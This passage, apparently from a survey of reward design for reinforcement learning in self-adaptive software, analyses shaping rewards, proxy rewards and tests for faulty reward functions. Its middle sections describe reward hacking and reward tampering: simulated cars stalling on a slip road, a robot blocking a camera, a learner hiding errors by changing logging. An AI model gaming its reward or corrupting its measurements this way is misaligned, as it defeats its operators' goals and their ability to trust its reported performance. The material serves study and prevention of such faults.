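Business processes, such as handling loan applications, have a delay problem like SWIM's. When a case seems likely to go wrong, a manager can intervene early, when this is more likely to work, or wait for a more reliable prediction. Suppose a missed deadline costs $100 and an intervention costs $20. Early on, a case has a 60% chance of missing its deadline, and an intervention has an 80% chance of preventing this. Acting early saves 0.6 × 0.8 × $100 − $20 = $28 on average. If the manager waits until the outcome is certain and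 an intervention then works 40% of the time, the average saving is 0.6 × (0.4 × $100 − $20) = $12. If a late intervention works 70% of the time, waiting saves $30 on average, slightly more than acting early.

The usual approach is to intervene when a prediction's reliability exceeds a threshold that developers choose using past data. Metzger, Kley and Palm (2020), in *Triggering Proactive Business Process Adaptations via Online Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the best threshold can change as processes, data and costs change. They instead used online reinforcement learning to decide when to intervene, giving the learner the predictions and their estimated reliability. On three public data sets from real processes, this lowered the cost of running the processes by 12.2% on average compared with the threshold method. They published the data and their code.

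An average over three data sets doesn't show how the method would perform on other data or against other methods. Metzger, Kley and colleagues (2023) acknowledge in *Automatically Reconciling the Trade-off between Prediction Accuracy and Earliness* that researchers had tested such methods on different data and against different baselines, which made it hard to choose among them. They compared the main methods on four public data sets with two kinds of prediction model and found that the best choice depends on the circumstances.

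The reward in such a system could copy the actual costs, subtracting $20 for each intervention and $100 for each missed deadline. The user study on explanations cites findings that such realism can slow learning. This is plausible when the cost arrives late. If a case takes 30 steps and the $100 is subtracted only at the end, the learner needs many cases to work out which of the 30 decisions mattered.

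#### An exact objective at every step

A reward can match the objective exactly and still arrive at every step. Middelhuis, Bukhsh and colleagues (2025), in *A Rollout-Based Algorithm and Reward Function for Efficient Resource Allocation*, wanted to minimise the average *cycle time* of a business process, which is the time from a case's arrival to its completion. They describe three rewards that earlier researchers had used, all of which arrive only when a case is finished:

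- One point per completed case. This ignores how long the case took.
- A penalty equal to the cycle time. A learner can avoid the penalty by not finishing cases.
- 1/(1 + cycle time). This overvalues very fast cases. Two cases that take 1 and 10 hours earn 0.59 points in total, while two that take 5 hours each earn 0.33, although their average is shorter.

Their own reward is −|C| × (t′ − t), where |C| is the number of unfinished cases and t′ − t is the time until the next decision. If three cases are open for eight hours, the reward is −24. Each case subtracts one point for every hour it is open, so the rewards add up to exactly minus the total cycle time. By Little's law, the average cycle time is the average number of open cases divided by the arrival rate. For example, if a case arrives every two hours on average and nine are open on average, the average cycle time is 18 hours.

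The same method would work for a website. If 30 requests arrive per second and 15 are in progress on average, the average response time is 0.5 seconds. Penalizing the number of requests in progress would therefore penalize latency without waiting for the requests to finish, and a slow request would count from the moment it arrives.

To learn from this reward, Middelhuis and colleagues used *rollouts*, which are simulations of what happens after each possible action. In each iteration, their software picks 5,000 random states. For every action available in each state, it runs 100 simulations of 100 decisions with the current policy. It trains a neural network to choose the action with the highest average return in each state, and keeps the new policy if it performs better than the old one.

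They tested this on six small processes for which they could compute the best policy, and compared it with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used learning algorithm. The table shows how far each method's average cycle time was above the optimum:

| Process | Rollouts, exact reward | PPO, exact reward | PPO, 1/(1 + cycle time) | Random choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low utilisation | 0.5% | 4% | 2% | 18% |
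| High utilisation | 3.8% | 3,801% | 10% | 101% |
| Slow server | 2.6% | 6,083% | 2% | 95% |
| Slow downstream | −0.3% | 2,422% | 0% | 15% |
| N-system | 0.2% | 1% | 34,440% | 12% |
| Parallel | 1.1% | 41% | 15% | 16% |

The slightly negative figure is within the margin of error. With rollouts, the exact reward led to a policy statistically indistinguishable from the optimum in all six processes. The published version, *A Rollout-Based Algorithm and Reward Function for Resource Allocation in Business Processes* (2025), also tests the method on processes of realistic size, where it matched or beat the best hand-written rules.

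But with PPO, the exact reward did worse than random choices in four of the six processes, and the flawed reward in the fourth column did better than the exact one in five of the six. Middelhuis and colleagues suggest two causes. Every reward is negative, which makes it hard for PPO to recognise a good action. Also, the return from an action depends on how much of the training episode is left, and the learner doesn't receive that information.

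These results fit the optimal reward problem well. An exact reward was best for a method that could simulate far ahead, while PPO often did better with a distorted one. But distorting the reward was risky, because in the N-system it led the learner to complete only one of two activities.

Rollouts are hard to use in a live system. The simulations for each available action add up to 50 million decisions per iteration, which would take 95 years at one decision a minute. The method therefore needs a good simulator, and building one requires much of the knowledge that developers of self-adaptive software lack.

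### Charging for changes or paying for them

Some autoscalers' rewards include a term for adapting. For SWIM, Feit and colleagues subtract 0.1 from each reward component for any change, partly to account for overhead and partly to keep the policy steady. The total is 0.7 points per change if the weights are applied to the 0.1 and 0.3 if they aren't, and the written description doesn't make clear which.

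The difference matters because it determines which improvements are too small to bother with. With γ = 0.9, a lasting gain is worth ten times its value per interval. A penalty of 0.7 therefore rules out any change that gains less than 0.07 points per interval, and a penalty of 0.3 rules out gains below 0.03. If only latency improves, the minimum worthwhile improvement is:

| Penalty per change | Latency below 1 s | Latency above 1 s |
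|---|---|---|
| 0.3 points | 7 ms | 150 ms |
| 0.7 points | 17 ms | 350 ms |

Below 1 second, both thresholds seem harmless and probably prevent pointless adjustments. Above 1 second, a learner with the larger penalty would reject a permanent improvement of a third of a second on an already slow site, unless the change led to further gains.

Su and colleagues do the opposite in SAIR and pay for changes. Their reward has terms for lower latency, lower cost, violations of the latency limit and the balance between latency and cost. It also includes what they call a proactive scaling bonus:

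bonus = 0.3 × severity × size of the change

The severity is the fraction by which the latency of the slowest 1% of requests exceeds the limit, so it is 0.2 if they are 20% over. The size of the change is roughly the number of copies added or removed, plus 0.5 for each service changed and smaller amounts for changes to processors and memory. The bonus is zero when no violation is under way, because the severity is then zero. Despite its name, the bonus therefore rewards reacting to violations rather than preventing them.

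The formula uses the absolute size of each change, so removing a copy counts as much as adding one. If latency is twice the limit, removing one copy of one service earns 0.3 × 1 × 1.5 = 0.45 points. Other terms discourage this if latency rises as a result. But if the service has capacity to spare, latency stays the same, and the learner gets the bonus as well as credit for the lower cost, even though it has done nothing about the violation.

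The bonus for a large change can exceed the penalty for a violation. Suppose latency is 20% over the limit and the learner adds two copies to each of three services. The size of the change is 7.5, so the bonus is 0.45 points. If latency stays 20% over the limit, the penalty is 1.2² − 1 = 0.44 points. The learner gains 0.01 points from these two terms even though its action didn't help, but the extra copies would also reduce the reward.

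SAIR has some protection against the worst consequences. It optimises each round separately, so it gains nothing by prolonging a violation to collect more bonuses later. It also limits the size of each change and requires 60 seconds between increases and 120 seconds between reductions. A learner that maximises a long-run return and has no such limits could learn to prolong violations.

The bonus helped in a test. When Su and colleagues removed it from their image-classification system, the latency of the slowest 1% of requests rose from 902 to 1,006 milliseconds, and throughput fell by 2.7%. This is modest evidence, because the figures are averages over three runs on one application. The bonus may help because SAIR stores only decisions with a positive total reward. During a serious violation, the penalty could make the total negative even for a sensible decision, and the bonus may keep more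 of these decisions in memory. If so, the bonus makes up for a limitation of the learner, as in the optimal reward problem, and a better memory rule might make it unnecessary.

### Extra rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

A *shaping reward* is an extra reward that guides learning without being part of the goal. *Potential-based shaping*, which Sorg and colleagues credit to Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), lets developers add such rewards without changing which policy is best.

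The developers first give each state *s* a number Φ(s), its *potential*, which represents how promising the state is. When the system moves from state *s* to state *s′*, the learner receives an extra reward:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over a long run, the discounted extra rewards add up to:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

Each potential after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the two cancel. For instance, γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels −γΦ(s₁) in the second. Only −Φ(s₀) remains, provided γ is below 1 and the potentials don't grow without limit. The learner is already in state s₀ when it chooses, so this term adds the same amount to the return of every action and every policy and can't change which is highest.

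The earlier bonus of 2.3 points for starting a server shows how this works. Let the potential be 2.3 when the extra server is running or booting and 0 when it isn't. With γ = 0.8, the extra rewards are:

- Starting the server: 0.8 × 2.3 − 0 = 1.84
- Keeping it for another interval: 0.8 × 2.3 − 2.3 = −0.46
- Removing it: 0 − 2.3 = −2.3

A learner that starts the server and removes it in the next interval gets 1.84 − 0.8 × 2.3 = 0. If it keeps the server forever, the small deductions also add up to 1.84, so the total is again 0. Starting and stopping servers at night no longer earns anything.

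The extra reward also can't correct short-sightedness, because shaping preserves the best policy for the learner's current γ. With γ = 0.8, the expected return from the dimmer is still 2.2 points higher than from the server. If that γ is wrong, the developers have to change it.

Shaping can give the learner information earlier, so that it finds the best policy sooner. The ideal potential of a state is the highest return available from it. With that potential, the reward plus the extra reward is 0 for the best action and negative for any worse one. In the server example with γ = 0.9, the learner would receive 0 for the server and −6.5 for the dimmer without having to wait for the server to boot. Nobody knows the ideal potential in advance. A rough estimate can still help, but a poor one may slow learning.

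This suits error budgets. The potential could be minus the expected refund, given the late minutes so far and the days left. If another late minute raises the chance of a $1,000 refund from 10% to 10.5%, the learner immediately loses about $5, instead of getting no signal until the budget runs out. The potential has to return to zero at the end of the month, or any potential left over would affect which policy is best.

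The guarantee applies to the best policy, not to the one a particular learner ends up with. Adding shaping may lead a learner with limited planning depth or an imprecise neural network to a different policy, which can be better or worse.

#### Applying the test to SWIM and SAIR

A potential-based extra reward depends only on where the system starts, where it ends and how many steps it takes. Developers can quickly test an extra reward by comparing two routes that match in all three. If the routes earn different extra rewards, the reward is not potential-based.

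SWIM's penalty does not meet this condition. Raising the dimmer and lowering it again incurs two penalties, while doing nothing for two intervals incurs none, even though both leave the system with the same settings. The penalty can therefore change which policy is best. Suppose traffic rises and falls every few minutes, and adjusting the dimmer to follow it gains 0.2 points per change before the penalty. Following the traffic is then the best policy without a penalty, but leaving the dimmer alone is best with a penalty of either 0.3 or 0.7.

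SAIR's bonus has the opposite problem. During a violation at twice the limit, adding a copy and later removing it earns 0.9 points in bonuses, while doing nothing earns none. Converting the bonus to the potential-based form wouldn't help, because SAIR ignores future rewards (γ = 0). The extra reward would then be −Φ(s), which is the same for every action and so can't guide the choice. In a system that treats each round separately, any bonus that affects the learner's choices can also change which choice scores highest. Developers then have to judge the results by the original goals, as Su and colleagues did when they measured latency and throughput with and without the bonus.

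An extra reward term can fail the test and still be right. If changes have a real cost, the best policy should make fewer of them, so a term for that cost should alter the policy. The cost of adapting then belongs in the goal, in the same units as the other costs, and in the utility function that developers use to compare controllers. A bonus that only guides learning should be left out of both. If developers counted SAIR's bonus when comparing controllers, for example, they would favour the one that made the biggest changes during violations.

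SWIM's penalty combines the two purposes, and developers could separate them. Starting a server has a measurable cost, mainly the rent for the minute in which it boots. If the cost component counts servers that are still booting, it already includes this rent, and counting it again would make the learner add servers too rarely. Moving the dimmer probably costs almost nothing, so it is hard to justify the same penalty for it as overhead. If visitors dislike recommendations that keep appearing and disappearing, steadiness is a goal, and the owner should decide how much revenue it is worth.

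## How a wrong reward function misleads learning

SAIR's bonus and SWIM's penalty for changes are deliberate additions to the goal, but many rewards differ from the goal by accident. *Reward misspecification* is a mismatch between what the reward function rewards and what its designers want. *Reward hacking* is behaviour that earns a high reward while failing the intended goal. Although a misspecified formula is wrong from the first day, hacking starts only when the learner finds a way to exploit the error. On a live system this may take weeks, so a faulty reward can pass its early tests.

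Five faults seem especially relevant to self-adaptive software. The website and autoscaler examples that illustrate them are invented.

### A goal left out

A learner ignores any effect that its reward function leaves out. Suppose a site's reward covers latency and server costs but not revenue. The site needs six servers at $0.10 an hour each when it shows optional recommendations, but only three for the same latency when it doesn't. The recommendations bring in $40 an hour, but the learner switches them off because that saves $0.30 an hour and the reward doesn't count the lost revenue.

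Developers can recognise this fault by a setting that stays at one end of its range whatever the traffic. Here the dimmer would stay at 0 even at four in the morning, when the servers have plenty of spare capacity for recommendations.

*Adaptive reinforcement learning of multi-agent ethically-aligned behaviours* (2023) describes a similar weakness in a simulated society of learners. One of its reward functions scores only how well the society avoids over-consumption, and the learners can satisfy it by consuming nothing. Others also score comfort, and one of them multiplies the two scores instead of adding them. If avoiding over-consumption scores 1 and comfort scores 0, the average is 0.5 but the product is 0, so a high score for avoiding over-consumption can't make up for a complete neglect of comfort.

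### A proxy that separates from the goal

A proxy reward usually correlates with the goal in the situations developers have seen. The learner looks for actions that raise the proxy, and some of them may do so without advancing the goal.

Suppose the reward for an autoscaler consists of the average latency of *completed* requests. In each interval, 900 quick requests and 100 heavy ones arrive, and the site abandons any request after 3 seconds. The learner can run five servers or four:

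| | Five servers | Four servers |
|---|---|---|
| 900 quick requests | 100 ms each | 120 ms each |
| 100 heavy requests | 2,500 ms each | All time out |
| Average latency of completed requests | 340 ms | 120 ms |
| Average if a timeout counts as 3,000 ms | 340 ms | 408 ms |

Removing a server makes every request slower, yet the measured latency falls by about 65% because the slowest requests time out and aren't measured. The reward rises while the number of completed requests falls, so a plot of both would reveal the problem. Counting each timeout as 3,000 milliseconds ranks the two options correctly. An owner who considers a failed request worse than a three-second wait would need a higher figure.

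This is an instance of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) models the effect for systems that generate text or other content. It splits the reward into a true part *q* and a spurious part *s*:

r = αq + (1 − α)s

Suppose α is 0.7, so most of the reward is accurate. An option with q = 0.8 and s = 0.1 earns 0.59. One with q = 0.6 and s = 0.9 earns 0.69, so the learner picks the worse option. In one example from the paper, training on such a reward lowers the true acceptance rate, although the reward had looked predictive before training.

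### One component that drowns the rest

A mistake in units can leave a component of a weighted sum with no effect on what the learner does. Suppose the reward is −latency − cost, with cost in dollars per hour, and a server costs $0.10 per hour. If latency is in milliseconds, adding a server is worthwhile whenever it saves more than 0.1 milliseconds, so the learner will rent almost any number of them. If latency is in seconds, the server has to save more than 100 milliseconds, so the learner will hardly ever rent one.

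Developers can detect this fault by deleting the smaller component, retraining the learner in a simulator and checking whether its choices change. If they don't, the component had no effect.

Zhao and colleagues warn that in self-adaptive systems with several goals, a learner may over-optimise the dominant goal and neglect the others. Masud, Wasi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks*, surveyed more than 50 papers on learners that write, repair or test code, and they report related problems with scaling and sensitivity to weights. One method they describe counts a score for reasoning quality only after the program has run successfully, so good reasoning can't make up for a program that fails.

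Large random swings in one component of the reward can also hide changes in the others. *A Transferable and Automatic Tuning of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a paper on phishing detection, recommends setting upper and lower bounds on the reward to limit the effect of outliers. As with clipping, the learner then earns no extra reward for improving beyond the bounds.

Searching for better weights takes many more training runs with each term added to the reward. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) tried seven values for each weight, from a tenth to ten times the scale of the main reward. With three added terms, this gives 7³ = 343 combinations, each of which needs its own training run.

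### A measurement the learner can influence

Some actions change a reading without changing the thing it measures. Suppose an application can log user activity in full or in part, and its reward subtracts 10 points for each percentage point of requests that the log records as errors. Full logging records errors in 2% of requests, while partial logging records only crashes, which occur in 0.2%. The learner gains 18 points per interval by switching to partial logging, without preventing any errors.

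In this case, the recorded errors drop when the logging level changes, while test requests from outside the system keep failing at the same rate. The best check is therefore a second measurement that the learner can't affect. Taking the error count from a separate monitor, and letting the learner control only the logs that aren't used to calculate the reward, would be safer still.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe et al., 2022) describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object. The robot positioned itself between the camera and the object, and the model that computed its reward wrongly rewarded it for this. The paper also discusses *reward tampering*, in which a learner corrupts the process that produces the reward, for example by interfering with a sensor.

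The same problem can affect a system that learns its reward function while it runs. *Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online* calls a reward-learning process *uninfluenceable* if the reward function it produces depends only on the environment and is outside the learner's control. A process that learns a site owner's priorities from complaints would not meet this condition if the learner could hide the complaint button.

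### A reward that goes stale

The prices and priorities in a reward function are often constants that learning doesn't update. Suppose the function counts a server at $0.10 an hour, and the hosting company raises the price to $0.30. Each of the last 20 servers brings in $0.20 an hour. The learner still counts a profit of $0.10 an hour on each, while the owner loses $0.10. Over a 30-day month, those 20 servers lose $1,440.

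Outdated prices in the reward function are hard to notice from inside the system because the learner's behaviour and reward do not change. The error shows up only when someone compares those prices with the invoice.

New situations can mislead a learner even if every constant is still correct. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) points out that designers write a reward with particular training scenarios in mind, and that the same reward may lead to undesired behaviour elsewhere. SWIM's revenue formula, for instance, counts every request that arrives. If a site normally gets 30 requests per second, showing recommendations with all of them might add 900 points of revenue per minute. If bots send another 270 requests per second, the total rises to 9,000 points per minute, although bots buy nothing. The learner then has ten times the usual incentive to keep the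 dimmer up, just when the site is overloaded.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose treating the written reward as evidence of what the designer wants rather than as an exact statement of it. In their method, the learner infers which true goals could have led the designer to write this reward for the training scenarios, and plans cautiously where those goals conflict.

### Why more capable learners need better rewards

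Dewey (2014) argues in *Reinforcement Learning and the Reward Engineering Principle* that designing rewards becomes both more important and harder as learners become more general and autonomous. For example, the learner in one version of a web application might suggest one of five actions, with an operator rejecting any bad suggestion, while the learner in another version controls ten optional features without supervision. The reward matters more in the second because nobody catches its errors, and it is harder to write because it has to rank 1,024 combinations of features correctly.

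Metzger and colleagues, citing Dewey, write that it is difficult to state accurately how a self-adaptive system should trade off its goals. They add that people may make mistakes when writing the reward function. SWIM's learner isn't very general, since it has only five actions, but it is autonomous because it changes the site without human approval.

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested whether more capable learners do more damage with a faulty reward. They used four simulated tasks: controlling some of the cars on a highway, setting social-distancing rules in an epidemic, giving insulin to a patient with diabetes, and playing the Atari game Riverraid. For each task they wrote a "true" reward and one or more faulty versions, for a total of nine faulty rewards. They trained learners on the faulty rewards, judged them by the true ones, and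 varied the size of the neural networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000.

As the networks grew, the true reward fell in five of the nine cases, and in four of those the fall was sudden:

| Fault in the reward | Cases | True reward fell | Fell suddenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right goals, wrong weights | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| A different quantity in place of the goal | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Right quantity, measured in only part of the system | 1 | 1 | 1 |

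Nine hand-picked cases are too few to show that wrong weights do less harm than wrong quantities. In the Atari game, one of the weightings that had seemed harmless lowered the true reward when Pan and colleagues trained the learner for longer.

#### The cars that never merged

A clear example is a highway with a slip road, where the learner controls some of the cars and a model of human driving controls the rest. The goal is a short average journey time, but the faulty reward function favors high average speed. Small networks learned to merge their cars into the traffic, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger networks stopped their cars on the slip road, so the cars on the highway never had to brake. This raised the average speed even though the stopped cars made no progress.

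Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose there are 20 cars, one of them on the slip road, and each has 2.7 kilometres to drive:

| | The car merges | The car waits 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the other 19 cars | 27 m/s | 30 m/s |
| Average speed while it waits or merges | 27 m/s | 28.5 m/s |
| Average journey time | 100 s | 150 s |

A stopped car can lower the average speed only by its own share, however long it waits, whereas each extra minute of waiting adds to the average journey time. Average speed therefore limits how much one user's delay can count. Yet it was the reward that gave the shortest waits at the simulated junction in Greater Manchester, so the same proxy can work well in one system and badly in another.

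#### What counts as more capable

Pan and colleagues also made their learners more capable in ways that resemble ordinary upgrades to a self-adaptive system. When they let the cars choose their acceleration more precisely, the faulty reward stayed about the same and the true reward fell. When they gave the epidemic learner more test results, the true reward tended to fall slightly. An autoscaler with a faulty reward could likewise perform worse after an engineer gives it finer control or better sensors, so it makes sense to re-examine the reward after each upgrade.

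The insulin task is a less convincing example of hacking. The faulty reward measured only the risk to the patient's health, while the true reward measured the expected cost of treatment. Larger networks lowered the risk but used more insulin. At $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin, avoiding one visit pays for about 4,200 units, but the larger network's treatment still cost more overall. Many patients would prefer that treatment anyway, so whether a behaviour counts as hacking depends on whose goal defines the true reward.

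Pan and colleagues then checked whether the faulty rewards had been poor proxies from the start, and found that most were strongly and positively correlated with the true rewards. Only the highway task with average speed had a negative correlation. So if an engineer finds in old logs that the reward rises and falls with customer satisfaction, this is only weak evidence that the reward is safe to maximise, because the logs come from a controller that wasn't trying to maximise it.

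Automatic detection was unreliable too. Pan and colleagues compared each learner's actions with those of a policy that people had checked, and flagged learners that behaved very differently. Every detector they tried scored below 60% on at least one task, compared with 50% for guessing.

### Rewards that fit one learner and fail with another

*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 24 experienced practitioners and found that 92% had designed their latest reward by trial and error. Such a reward may come to suit the algorithm and settings that the developers used while adjusting it, which the paper calls *overfitting*.

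One test of this used a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The learner has 200 steps, and the goal is to spend as few of them hungry as possible. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. A reward function for this task consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

Booth and colleagues tested 5,196 such reward functions with Q-learning, training ten learners on each. They ranked the rewards by how long the learners stayed fed during training, then repeated the test with a different discount factor or learning rate. They compared the rankings using a correlation measure, where 1 means the same order and about 0 means unrelated orders. The correlation was 0.07 when the discount factor changed from 0.99 to 0.8 and 0.11 when the learning rate changed, so how well a reward worked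 with one setting barely predicted how well it worked with the other.

With only ten learners per reward function, random variation probably accounts for some of the disagreement. The extreme cases are more reliable, because Booth and colleagues ran them 1,000 more times. One reward function gave learners 0.1 points when they were fed and not thirsty, and subtracted 1 point in every other state. With a discount factor of 0.8, learners spent about 94,000 of 400,000 training steps fed, compared with about 13,000 at 0.99.

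Changing the algorithm had a similar effect. Booth and colleagues compared four algorithms on 107 rewards that people had written, and most of the algorithms' rankings of those rewards were unrelated. With one reward, learners stayed fed for 232,055 of a million steps using DDQN and for 107 steps using A2C. The gap narrowed in 30 further runs, to averages of about 139,000 and 15,000 steps.

#### Thirty experts and one small grid

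Booth and colleagues also gave 30 people with training in reinforcement learning an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings for the same task. Although the task was tiny, 53% submitted a reward whose best policy was wrong for at least some positions of the food and water. Most of these rewards worked when food and water were close together and failed when they were far apart.

The most common cause was scoring each state by how good it seemed. One participant gave 1 point for being fed and not thirsty, 0.3 for hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 for fed but thirsty, and −1 for hungry and thirsty. With these scores, the best policy is to stay at the water and drink forever. If the food is nine steps away, the learner has a 0.9⁹ = 39% chance of getting there before it is thirsty again, so it does better to stay and collect the 0.3. A website's developers could make the same mistake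 by giving a small positive score to "slow but still working". If recovery involves a few minutes of worse performance, the learner may leave the site slow.

Of the 22 participants who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layouts, 15 (68%) had overfitted by Booth and colleagues' definition, meaning they had tried and dropped a reward that did clearly better with at least one of three standard algorithms. "Clearly better" meant 20,000 more fed steps over 5,000 rounds of training, a low threshold equal to 4 steps out of 200 per round. But some gaps were far larger, and one participant dropped a reward that scored 138,092 with DDQN in favour of one that scored 1,031.

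This evidence all comes from one small grid, and most participants were students. But a similar reversal has since appeared in research on business processes. In experiments by Middelhuis and colleagues (2025), the exact reward worked best with simulated rollouts, while PPO usually did better with a distorted one. The result of comparing two algorithms with a single reward can therefore partly reflect which algorithm that reward suits.

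Following Booth and colleagues' finding, Mone, Osika and colleagues (2026) examine a related problem in *Objective-Behavior Alignment*, that policies with nearly equal scores can behave very differently. In their modified version of Deep-Sea Treasure, the submarine can search to the left or the right. Neighbouring policies on the Pareto front have similar scores for treasure and time but go in opposite directions. If one side were another country's waters, the difference would matter a great deal but could not be seen in the scores.

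Their software records 50 runs of each policy, summarises the sequences of states and actions with a neural network, and flags pairs of policies that get similar scores but behave differently. A person still has to decide whether a difference matters. For a website, this could help developers notice a goal they had left out, such as not changing the page layout while people are using it.

### How much of the evidence comes from self-adaptive software

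Little of the evidence on misspecified rewards comes from self-adaptive software. Pan and colleagues' evidence comes from simulated driving, a simulated epidemic, a medical simulator and a game, and Booth and colleagues' comes from a grid world. Metzger and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues describe misspecification as a problem for self-adaptive systems, but mainly to justify their own methods. Three studies from earlier sections give more direct evidence, of varying strength. The clearest failure is in scheduling, where a distorted reward led Middelhuis and colleagues' learner to complete only one of two activities. In networking, Nagib and colleagues' weighted-reward learner sacrificed the latency limit that the operator wanted to protect. In autoscaling, Shaikh and colleagues' learner earned a high efficiency score with mostly idle processors, though the owner may have wanted the spare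 capacity.

Only the autoscaler ran on real machines, and it is the most ambiguous case. There is strong evidence that faulty rewards can mislead learners, because it has happened across very different tasks and algorithms. It is much less certain how often it happens in working autoscalers or networks.

### When is a proxy safe to maximise?

Skalse and colleagues formally define a proxy and a true reward as *hackable* if one policy can score higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward. If no such pair of policies exists, improving the proxy reward never lowers the true reward.

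They illustrate this with a robot that can clean three rooms, each worth 1 point to the owner. A proxy that pays 1 point each for the attic and the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen is unhackable. A proxy that pays only for the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, even though the owner values those two rooms together twice as much. Leaving out details is safe here as long as all the missing details together matter no more than any single one that remains.

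Their main theorem is much less encouraging. If the learner can use any policy, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value. An invented example with three policies shows why:

| Policy | True reward | Proxy |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 |
| B | 6 | 5 |
| C | 0 | 0 |
| A on 55% of days, C on the rest | 5.5 | 5.5 |

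The proxy puts A, B and C in the right order, but it ranks the mixture above B, although the mixture's true reward is lower. The proxy would rank every such mixture correctly only if it placed B exactly six-tenths of the way from C to A, as the true reward does. Skalse and colleagues prove the result for policies that choose at random separately in each state, and it still holds if the learner considers only nearly optimal policies or only slightly random ones.

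The theorem assumes a finite number of states and actions and a reward that depends only on the current step. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that the definition is also very strict. One badly ranked pair of policies makes a proxy hackable, even if the difference is tiny or the learner would never come across those policies. A proxy can therefore be hackable without the learner ever hacking it.

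#### What this means for a system with few actions

Skalse and colleagues prove that any finite set of policies has some useful unhackable proxy, provided at least two of the policies behave differently. If the site in the example can use only A, B or C and never mixes them, the proxy in the table is safe.

Having only five actions does not make SWIM safe. A policy picks an action in every state, so even with ten states there are 5¹⁰, or almost 10 million, deterministic policies. The theorem also guarantees only that some unhackable proxy exists, and the developers' own formula may not be it. A system with a single state and five actions would have only five deterministic policies, and so ten pairs of policies to compare. Developers could measure the goal and the proxy for each policy and compare the rankings directly.

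The main theorem also applies when dangerous actions are removed, because the learner can still choose at random among the rest. But removing them does limit the damage. If the software always keeps at least three of the site's servers running, a faulty reward can't lead the learner to run only one.

Skalse and colleagues recommend that developers validate a learned policy before deploying it. This is harder with online learning, because the policy keeps changing after validation. Developers would have to repeat the check regularly or stop learning once the policy is good enough.

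#### A looser definition

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a definition of reward hacking closer to what an owner would worry about. It starts from a *base policy*, such as typical human driving, and considers only proxies that correlate with the true reward under that policy. Hacking occurs when a learner that optimises the proxy earns a lower true reward than the base policy.

For a self-adaptive system, the natural base policy is the rules the learner replaced. Suppose the owner wants to complete as many requests as possible. If the old rules completed all 1,000 requests and the learner completes 900, the learner has hacked its reward. If the old rules completed 850, the learner hasn't, even though a better reward might have led it to complete all 1,000. The definition therefore covers learners that made things worse, but not those that only fell short of what was possible.

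Guarantees become possible under this looser definition. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses feedback to correct a faulty proxy. It proves, under its assumptions, that the best policy for the corrected reward does at least as well on the true reward as the reference policy, which rules out hacking in this sense. Like the guarantees for multipliers, this one doesn't cover a learner that is still exploring.

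## Testing a reward function and finding its faults

Developers can find many of these faults before the learner makes its first decision. A reward function is a formula, so they can calculate the return of any sequence of events, including one that has never happened.

### Ranking a few trajectories by hand

A *trajectory* is a record of what the system did over a period and what happened as a result. The simplest check is to write down a few trajectories, rank them by judgement, and see whether their returns give the same order.

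Suppose traffic to the SWIM site rises suddenly and stays high. The site has four servers and the dimmer is at 1. A developer writes three versions of the next five minutes, with invented numbers:

- *Add*: The software starts a server in each of the first two minutes and leaves the dimmer alone. Latency is 2 seconds in the first minute, 1 second in the second, and 0.2 seconds after that.
- *Dim*: The software lowers the dimmer to 0.5 and then to 0. Latency is 1 second in the first minute and 0.2 seconds after that.
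- *Wait*: The software does nothing, and latency stays at 2 seconds.

The owner earns good money from recommendations, and ranks Add first, Dim second and Wait last. It's best to get this ranking before calculating anything, so that the numbers don't influence it.

The developer then applies the satisfaction formula and the weights of 4, 2 and 1 from Feit and colleagues. Say that revenue scores 0.6 per minute with full content and 0.4 without, a server costs 0.25 points per minute, and each change subtracts 0.3. The totals for the five minutes, after weighting, are:

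| | Satisfaction | Revenue | Servers | Changes | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add | −0.40 | 6.00 | −7.25 | −0.60 | −2.25 |
| Dim | 3.06 | 4.20 | −5.00 | −0.60 | 1.66 |
| Wait | −11.00 | 6.00 | −5.00 | 0 | −10.00 |

Wait correctly ranks last, but Dim scores higher than Add. Dim stays ahead if the traffic stays high, because two extra servers subtract 0.50 points per minute and the recommendations add only 0.40. A learner with this reward would leave the recommendations off all day.

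The developer can't tell from the misranked pair alone what to change. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* points out that one can either raise the reward for the better trajectory or lower it for the worse one. Here, even making servers free would leave Add 1.67 points behind because of its two slow minutes. Raising the weight of revenue would work. Add beats Dim if that weight is above about 6.4, and Dim still beats Wait if it is below about 14.9. Each further trajectory the owner ranks can narrow this range or show that no weight fits. The owner may also look at the two slow minutes and decide that Dim was better after all, in which case the reward can stay as it is.

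The trajectories have to be long enough to include the consequences that matter, and the discount factor has to be high enough for those consequences to count. Knox, in *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, suggests calculating how many decisions ahead a reward loses 90% of its value, which is log 0.1 / log γ. At one decision a minute, that is 22 minutes for γ = 0.9 and nearly four hours for γ = 0.99. The table above uses no discounting, so the developer should repeat the check with the learner's own γ. If the order of the trajectories changes, the fault is in the discounting and the weights don't need to change.

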